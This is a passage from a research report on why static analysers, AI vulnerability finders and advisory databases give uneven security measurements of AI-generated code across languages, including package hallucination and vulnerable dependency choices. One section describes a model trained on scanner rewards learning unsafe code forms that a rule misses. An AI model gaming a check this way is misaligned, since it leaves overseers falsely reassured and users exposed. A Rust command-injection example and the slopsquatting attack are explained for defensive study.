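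A scanner's settings can also hide flaws. CodeQL checks for log injection, one of the most common flaws in generated code, only in its extended rule set, which users have to select. A default scan would therefore miss it in every language. According to GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.1* (2026), the default set had 497 security rules covering 170 weaknesses in July 2026, and the extended set added 131 rules and 32 weaknesses. Together they cover about a fifth of the 956 weaknesses in MITRE's catalogue, though many of the others are too general for a rule or concern hardware.

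Claims about coverage can also be broader than the rules. When full support for Rust arrived in October 2025, GitHub announced in *CodeQL scanning Rust and C/C++ without builds is now generally available* (2025) that CodeQL identified issues in all but one of the OWASP Top 10, which are broad categories of risk. Injection is a single category, so a rule for SQL injection is enough to claim some coverage of it, even though CodeQL has no command injection rule for Rust.

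New rules can also distort comparisons over time. If a company scanned its generated Rust code in early 2025 and again in 2026, the number of alerts could rise only because CodeQL had added support for Rust. To compare two releases of a model, researchers need to scan both sets of programs with the same version of the analyser.

### When the worse language looks safer

Two numbers describe how a scanner distorts a vulnerability rate. Recall is the share of flawed programs that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound programs that it flags anyway. Then

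**observed rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate**

In a hypothetical example with no false alarms, 40% of Python programs are flawed and the scanner catches 80% of them, so it flags 32% of all Python programs. In Lua, 60% of programs are flawed but the scanner catches only 30% of them, so it flags 18%. Lua looks much safer than Python even though more of its programs are flawed.

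With these true rates and 80% recall in Python, Lua looks safer than Python whenever the scanner's recall in Lua is below about 53%. False alarms don't necessarily correct this error. If the scanner also flagged 10% of the secure programs in each language, the observed rates would be 38% for Python and 22% for Lua.

Uneven scanner coverage can also make languages look more different than they are. If Veracode's analyser caught every flaw in Java but only about 60% of flaws in other languages, its results would show the same wide gap between Java and the rest even if the code were equally insecure in all of them. There is no evidence that this is the case, but pass rates alone can't rule it out.

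A scanner can also distort the measurement of transfer. Suppose that training in Python lowers the true rate by 20 points in both languages of the invented example, which is full transfer:

| | True rate, before and after | Observed rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Python (80% recall) | 40% → 20% | 32% → 16% |
| Lua (30% recall) | 60% → 40% | 18% → 12% |
| Transfer ratio | 20 ÷ 20 = 1 | 6 ÷ 16 = 0.375 |

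Without false alarms, the observed transfer ratio is

**true ratio × recall in the untrained language ÷ recall in the trained language**

An experiment that trains a model in a well-covered language such as Python and tests it in a poorly covered one will therefore tend to understate transfer, and swapping the two languages would overstate it.

The share of flaws removed is less sensitive to scanner recall. Training removed half of Python's flaws and a third of Lua's, and the observed rates show the same reductions because recall cancels out when the rate after training is divided by the rate before. This works only if recall is the same before and after training and there are few false alarms. If the model has only learned to write its flaws in a form that the scanner's rules don't match, recall falls and the observed rate drops even though the true rate hasn't.

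### How much do scanners miss?

Code scanners can miss most of the weaknesses in generated code. In an early test of GitHub Copilot's code, cited by Santos de Moura and colleagues, the SecurityEval team found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples with CodeQL and in 73.84% by manual inspection. If the manual inspection was right and CodeQL raised no false alarms, CodeQL caught 25% of the affected samples.

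SecurityEval's tasks are in Python, so low recall is not limited to neglected languages. CodeQL has gained rules since then, but it still caught only 29% of the vulnerable files in Chang and colleagues' more recent trial on Python translations. The detector built for CyberSecEval, another benchmark, had a recall of 79% against manual labels. A scanner can do well on the patterns its makers had in mind, so its results depend on how closely the generated code resembles those patterns.

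Other methods suggest how much a scan might miss. IOActive's detectors flagged 18.5% of generated C files. Santos de Moura and colleagues also cite a study by Tihanyi and colleagues that used formal verification, which analyses a program mathematically, and found that at least 62% of 331,000 C programs from nine models were vulnerable. The programs, models and definitions differed, so scanner misses can't explain the whole difference, but it is too large to treat both figures as the vulnerability rate of generated C.

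In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested four leading methods for making models write secure code. Earlier studies had mostly relied on CodeQL alone to find flaws, and had tested whether a model's code worked on a separate set of tasks. Dai and colleagues checked security and function on the same programs, using three static analysers and two language models to look for flaws. CodeQL missed several vulnerabilities, which made it harder to tell how much the methods had improved security.

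The methods also made code more secure but less functional, often by deleting the vulnerable lines or producing code unrelated to the task. Counting only alerts would make those deletions look like successes. When code had to be both working and secure, many of the methods reduced the original model's performance by more than 50%.

Correcting for differences in scanner coverage would require measuring the same scanner's recall on the same flaw in several languages, and none of these figures do that. Researchers could make this comparison with the 380,800 generated programs that Santos de Moura and colleagues have released along with exploit test results. They could run CodeQL and Semgrep on the programs that failed those tests and count how many each scanner flags in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Scanning the programs that passed would give a rough false alarm rate, though some of those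 alerts would point to real flaws that the exploit tests don't cover.

That would still leave out Rust and PHP, for which BaxBench's applications would be more useful. Those applications would also test scanners more fairly, because a complete web application contains the sources of untrusted input that a single function lacks.

### One missing rule, three uses

The same scanner can judge a benchmark, supply a signal in training and check code before release. Command injection in Rust shows what happens when a rule is missing. Suppose a program has to convert an image whose file name comes from a user:

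```rust
// unsafe: the shell reads the file name as part of the command
Command::new("sh").arg("-c").arg(format!("convert {} out.png", name))

// safer: the file name is a separate argument, and no shell reads it
Command::new("convert").arg(name).arg("out.png")
```

A user who submits the name `x; rm -r data` makes the first version delete the `data` folder. CodeQL's list of Rust rules has none for command injection, so CodeQL should not flag either version for it.

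A benchmark would count both versions as secure, so a model that always wrote the unsafe one could get a perfect score. Damie and colleagues warn that a benchmark that relies on an analyser can cover only the types of flaw that the analyser supports.

Developers might train a model only on examples that pass a scan, or reward it for code that raises no alerts. If the scanner misses a flaw, the safe and unsafe versions of the code would earn the same security reward, so training would not favor the safe one. If the unsafe version passed the functional tests slightly more often, training would make it more common.

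The scanner would again find nothing before release. The training data, the benchmark and the final scan would all appear clean because of the same missing rule, so their agreement would be false reassurance. Using two analysers with separately written rules would make it less likely that the flaw is missed, and an exploit test that tries a malicious file name would expose it even if nobody had written a rule for it.

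An incomplete scanner rule could do more damage in training than a missing one. If a model loses reward whenever it writes one unsafe form, it can avoid the penalty by writing the safe version, using an unsafe form that the rule doesn't recognize, or leaving out the feature. Functional tests on the same program catch the missing feature but not the unrecognized unsafe form.

### Do AI vulnerability finders fill the gap?

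A language model doesn't need a separate parser and rules for each language, so it could check code that conventional scanners can't. GitHub now offers this for some languages that CodeQL doesn't support. GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests* describes a tool that checks proposed changes to code such as PHP, shell scripts, Terraform and Dockerfiles. It looks for nine broad kinds of problem, including unsafe commands built from strings, weak cryptography and risky settings.

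GitHub's *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests* (2026) announced the tool's public preview in July, when users still had to enable CodeQL. By November, the tool could run without CodeQL's default setup and even if no CodeQL analysis had succeeded.

It is unclear how well GitHub's system works in each language. GitHub reports that in internal testing the system processed more than 170,000 findings in 30 days and that over 80% of developers' feedback was positive. That feedback may indicate how often the system raises false alarms, but not how many flaws it misses, because developers can't rate flaws they were never shown. The announcement describes coverage of PHP, shell scripts, Dockerfiles and Terraform as strong but doesn't give recall for any of them.

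AI Scan also leaves some gaps in languages that CodeQL does support, because it runs only when a change includes a language or framework that CodeQL doesn't cover. A change made up entirely of ordinary Rust would not trigger it, so both tools could miss the unsafe image converter. A project can set CodeQL alerts to block a change, but AI Scan's findings are only advisory, so a Python project could require a fix for a flaw that would only produce a warning in a PHP project.

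Public competitions have concentrated on languages that already had good tools. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, teams built systems that find and repair vulnerabilities automatically, and the final in August 2025 used open-source projects in C and Java. The systems found flaws that the organizers had planted and 18 real ones, six in C and 12 in Java. These results don't show whether the systems would do as well in PHP or Lua.

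Damie and colleagues' tests have a similar limit. When they asked 14 models to pick the more secure of two versions of a function, the models averaged 0.777 in C and C++ and 0.770 in Java. The similar scores are encouraging, but choosing between two versions is easier than finding a flaw in a project, and both languages have many published vulnerabilities that models could have learned from.

An AI model used to find vulnerabilities may share the weaknesses of the model that wrote the code. Damie and colleagues object to using language models as judges for this reason, since a benchmark is meant to test whether such models can be trusted on security. If a model writes insecure Lua because its training data included little secure Lua, a similar model checking that code may miss the flaws too. The risk is smaller when a model can recognize a flaw but writes it anyway, as Sun and colleagues'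 agents often did in C and C++.

Researchers could test whether an AI finder's recall falls in the same languages as that of older scanners by running it on the vulnerable BaxBench applications in Python, PHP, Ruby and Rust. The exploit tests have already established which attacks work on these applications, so researchers could measure how many of the known vulnerabilities the finder detects in each language.

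## How do package ecosystems differ in the risks they add and the checks they offer?

A model can write secure code and still make a program vulnerable by choosing an unsafe library. Most programs use other people's code, which they download as packages from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The packages a program needs are its dependencies, and a file called a manifest lists them. A Python manifest can be as short as this:

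```
jinja2==2.4.1
numpy>=2
```

The first line specifies one exact version of Jinja2, a library for web page templates. The second allows NumPy version 2 or newer. A package manager installs the listed packages and any others they depend on.

A model can name a package that doesn't exist, which an attacker can then create, or it can pick a known vulnerable version of a real package.

### Invented packages in Python and JavaScript

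Spracklen and colleagues looked for invented packages in 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Models invented packages more often in JavaScript than in Python.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models and found the opposite order. These are the shares of package mentions that were invented:

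| Model | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% |

Some of Python's excess may come from the way Churilov counted. A Python package's import name can differ from its package name, as when `import PIL` loads `pillow`. Churilov removed such cases with a list of about 1,157 known import names, but rarer ones still count as invented packages. JavaScript programs normally import a package under its own name, so this error mostly inflates the Python rate.

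Which language does worse also varies in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). In eight side-by-side comparisons, JavaScript was worse in four, Python was worse in three, and one was a tie. Hallucination rates ranged from 8% to 40%, but the two languages were never more than 10 percentage points apart in any comparison. Neither language seems reliably safer.

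### Rust names borrowed from elsewhere

Rust's packages are called crates. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, on 2,794 Rust tasks and found that 22% of the crates named in the code didn't exist.

That is several times Churilov's rates, but the two studies counted different things. About 45% of the invented crates were really modules, which are parts of an existing library that the model had mistaken for separate packages:

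```rust
use thread::spawn;        // looks for a crate called "thread"
use std::thread::spawn;   // correct: part of the standard library
```

Without those, the rate would be about 12%. Even that may be too high, because five of the ten most common "crates" look like parsing errors. Names such as `trefcell` and `thashset` are probably the Rust types `RefCell` and `HashSet` with a stray "t" in front, perhaps left over from a tab character.

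A wrong name in Rust source code is also less dangerous at first, because Rust downloads a crate only if the manifest lists it. The program above fails to compile. A developer or an agent might then try to fix the error by adding a crate called `thread`. Crates can run code during the build, so if that crate is malicious, it could do harm before anyone runs the program.

Some of the invented names seem to come from other ecosystems. Zheng and colleagues judged that 38.9% of the names that appeared more than ten times, excluding the misplaced modules, clearly belonged elsewhere. Examples include `queryparser` from Python and `winuser` from Windows. Knowledge of one ecosystem can therefore mislead a model in another, because a package name, unlike a general security remedy, usually works in only one language.

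### Who can register an invented name

An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, note which packages in the answers don't exist, and publish malware under one of those names. A developer who later asks a similar question may get code that uses that name, then install the attacker's package. People call this slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

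Anyone with an email address can publish a package on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a first upload. Churilov estimates that an attacker would pay about $1,160 in model fees to collect package names on the scale of his study.

Publishing a malicious package under an invented name works best when models invent that name repeatedly. In the study by Spracklen and colleagues, 81% of the invented names came from only one model, and *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that newer models mostly make one-off mistakes. But Churilov found 104 names that all five tested models invented, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. One malicious package under such a name could reach users of all five models.

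Registry rules prevent outsiders from registering some of these names. On npm, only the organization that owns a prefix can publish packages whose names begin with it. Four of the 16 JavaScript names begin with `@ember/`, which belongs to the makers of the Ember framework, so no one else can register them. PyPI bans certain names and treats some different spellings as the same name. Its security team told Churilov that these rules left 41 names open to registration out of more than 100 on an earlier list.

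Go packages usually take their names from the web address of their code, such as `github.com/containers/buildah`. An attacker can't publish a package under `containers` without control of that account. But if the model also invents the account name, the attacker may be able to register it.

Only 25 of 2,282 invented package names had become real packages about six months after the models produced them, and at least one of those packages had contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware. npm had put harmless placeholders under 13 of these names.

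Checking that a package exists doesn't stop the attack, since the attacker's package exists too. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a classifier flagged 179 of 823 Python package suggestions from coding models that run on a user's own computer. About half of the flagged suggestions named packages that were already on PyPI but had suspicious descriptions or other details. That doesn't prove they were malicious, and the most common, `pil`, is probably a confusion with Pillow's import name.

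### Old versions

Models often recommend package versions with known vulnerabilities when they have to rely on memory. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow. When the prompt asked for a version number beside each import, 37% to 56% of the answers included at least one vulnerable version, depending on the model. Most of the vulnerabilities had been public before the model's training data ended. The models tended to choose the same popular versions. For the web library Requests, 75% of the version numbers they gave were 2.31.0.

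These rates are probably higher than a typical developer would see, because the study used only libraries with at least one past vulnerability. Wang and colleagues also counted an import with no version number as the latest release, which may explain why Django 6.0.1 was the most common vulnerable version in their results. The study recorded it for all ten models, but Django 6.0 came out in December 2025, after the training data of nine of them ended.

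Agents can look up package versions instead of relying on memory. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two agents ten tasks in each of six ecosystems and ran every task three times. The table shows how often the agent chose something other than the latest release, out of the runs where it used the expected package.

| Ecosystem | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
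| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |

An outdated version isn't necessarily vulnerable, so these figures can't be compared directly with those of Wang and colleagues. Still, the agents never chose an outdated version in Python, where models working from memory did badly. This is mainly because the agents usually added Python packages with `uv add`, a command that finds the latest release automatically. Rust, Go and JavaScript have similar commands.

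GitHub Actions has no such command, and both agents wrote version numbers from memory. For example, they asked for version 4 of a common component when the latest was 7.0.1. For Maven, Opus checked the registry before writing the manifest in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek did so in 14. Much of the difference between ecosystems therefore comes from their tools, just as a library's safe default can hide what a model would otherwise do. However, Opus looked up most of its Java versions without such a command and didn't do the same for GitHub Actions.

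Sharma and colleagues' tool, YUL, checks every version against the registry and rejects old ones. With YUL, Opus switched to the latest release in 39 of the 42 runs where it had first chosen an older one, and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54. Telling models to choose safe versions may not work as well. Wang and colleagues found that such instructions made no meaningful difference, while giving models a list of versions to use helped substantially.

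Vulnerable choices are less common in real projects than in Wang and colleagues' test. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes on GitHub across seven ecosystems. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A safe version was available in 87% of the agents' cases. But the agents and people may have been doing different kinds of work, and the study doesn't report rates by ecosystem.

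### Which ecosystems have advisories

All these counts of vulnerable versions include only vulnerabilities that someone has reported. An advisory database lists known vulnerabilities with the packages and versions they affect. A dependency scanner reads a project's manifest, or a list of the exact versions installed, and looks up each package in the database. Unlike a static analyser, it doesn't need to examine the project's own code.

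OSV's *A distributed vulnerability database for Open Source* gives an example from Buildah, a Go package for building software containers. The record marks the flaw as introduced in version 0 and fixed in version 1.25.0. A scanner reports a version if

**introduced ≤ version < fixed**

so it would report version 1.24 but not 1.25.

OSV combines records from many databases, including the GitHub Advisory Database, where staff review each advisory for packages from 12 supported ecosystems. The table shows GitHub's May 2026 counts of reviewed advisories and the number of records in OSV's *Vulnerability Database*.

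| Ecosystem | Reviewed by GitHub | OSV records |
|---|---|---|
| Maven (Java) | Over 5,000 | 7,135 |
| Composer (PHP) | Over 5,000 | 7,294 |
| npm (JavaScript) | Over 5,000 | 231,723 |
| PyPI (Python) | Over 5,000 | 26,288 |
| Go | 3,821 | 9,773 |
| crates.io (Rust) | 1,357 | 3,024 |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 1,059 | 5,462 |
| NuGet (C#) | 939 | 1,957 |
| Hex (Erlang, Elixir) | 61 | 436 |
| Swift | 54 | 61 |
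| GitHub Actions | 50 | 63 |
| Pub (Dart) | 13 | 12 |
| Julia | Unsupported | 1,713 |
| Hackage (Haskell) | Unsupported | 37 |
| CRAN (R) | Unsupported | 14 |
| Conan and vcpkg (C, C++) | Unsupported | Not listed |

The OSV figures count records rather than separate flaws, and one flaw can have records from several databases. They also include malicious packages, which helps explain npm's enormous total.

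Vulnerability advisories cover PHP packages much better than static analysers cover PHP code. According to GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends*, PHP packages accounted for 20% of the 24,668 advisories reviewed by the end of 2025, second only to Java's 24%. A developer may therefore get a warning about a vulnerable PHP library but none about the same kind of flaw in the project's own PHP code.

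In an unsupported ecosystem, an advisory may exist without anyone getting an alert. In May 2026, GitHub's advisory database had an entry for a Perl cryptography library that generated seeds with Perl's ordinary `rand` function, whose output an attacker may be able to predict. The entry was unreviewed, and GitHub's alert service, Dependabot, doesn't send alerts for unreviewed entries. According to GitHub's documentation, its malware advisories cover only npm. OSV also has records of malicious PyPI packages, so a scanner that uses OSV may catch a malicious Python package that Dependabot would miss.

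### Why C and C++ are hard to scan

C and C++ have no dominant registry. Conan and vcpkg are package managers for them, but many projects use neither. A C program might use a library that came with the operating system, or its programmers might have copied the library's source code into their own project years ago. The program itself contains only a line such as this:

```c
#include <zlib.h>
```

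The C line `#include <zlib.h>` names a file from zlib, a compression library, but not the version. A scanner that relies on manifests has nothing to look up. Even a known version can mislead, because a Linux distribution may fix an old release without adopting the new version number. A copy that programmers have edited may not match any published version.

OSV partly avoids this problem by letting users search by commit hash, an identifier for one exact state of a project's source code, which works if the programmers know which commit they copied. OSV also has tens of thousands of records for Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu, which cover many C libraries installed with the operating system. Some commercial databases cover more, such as Snyk's *Find out if you have vulnerabilities that put you at risk*, which has separate categories for Conan packages and for other C and C++ code.

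So the usual free tools are less likely to flag an old C library chosen by a model than an old Python one. None of the studies of version choices described here includes C or C++. Researchers could start with tasks that require a Conan package, where the manifest gives a version, but the results would be of little use for understanding projects that copy their libraries.

### Is the vulnerable function called?

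A basic dependency scanner reports a vulnerable version of a library even if the program never uses the flawed code. If only one of a library's 200 functions is flawed, most programs that use the library may be safe.

Go has an official tool, govulncheck, that follows the calls in a program to see whether they can reach a function with a known vulnerability. It uses a database that lists the affected functions for many vulnerabilities. Rust's advisory database can also list affected functions, which makes a similar check possible. In Python and JavaScript, it is harder to rule out a call because a program can decide which function to call while it is running. Several companies sell tools that do such checks for these and other languages.

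Differences between scanners complicate comparisons between ecosystems. If researchers used govulncheck for Go and an ordinary scanner for Python, a model's Go programs would seem to have fewer vulnerable dependencies even if its choices were equally poor in both languages. Matching only package names and versions in both would be fairer, though it would overstate the danger in each.

### Few flaws or little scrutiny?

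R has 14 records in OSV and Julia has 1,713, although R has about 12 times as many public repositories on GitHub. The difference more likely reflects how each community finds and records vulnerabilities than how secure its packages are. If Wang and colleagues had run their study in R, they would have found almost no vulnerable versions, whatever the models chose.

An ecosystem's advisory count can change considerably with how closely people look for vulnerabilities. Go accounted for 17% of the advisories that GitHub reviewed in 2025, compared with 11% of the whole database. GitHub attributes this largely to a campaign to find Go advisories it had missed. The count also depends on how many reviewers there are. According to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records*, staff published 1,560 reviewed advisories in May 2026, more than five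 times the usual number, and still couldn't keep up with new reports.

Popular packages also attract more attention than obscure ones. *Open Source, Open Threats* (2025) reports an average of 4.92 vulnerabilities per vulnerable package in PHP and 3.96 in C and C++, compared with 1.75 in npm. The higher averages may be due to a few unusually flawed packages in PHP, C and C++, or to researchers repeatedly examining the same ones.

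To tell few flaws from little scrutiny, researchers could have two teams separately examine the same random sample of packages. The overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many flaws there are:

**estimated total = flaws found by team A × flaws found by team B ÷ flaws found by both**

Suppose two teams each find 20 flaws in a sample of R packages. If both teams found 16 of the same flaws, the estimated total is 25, and they have found nearly all of them. If they share only 4, the estimated total is 100, and most are still undiscovered. Repeating this with Python packages of similar size and purpose would show whether R packages really have fewer flaws. The estimates would probably be too low, because both teams would tend to find the easy flaws, but the comparison would still be useful if the bias were similar in both languages.
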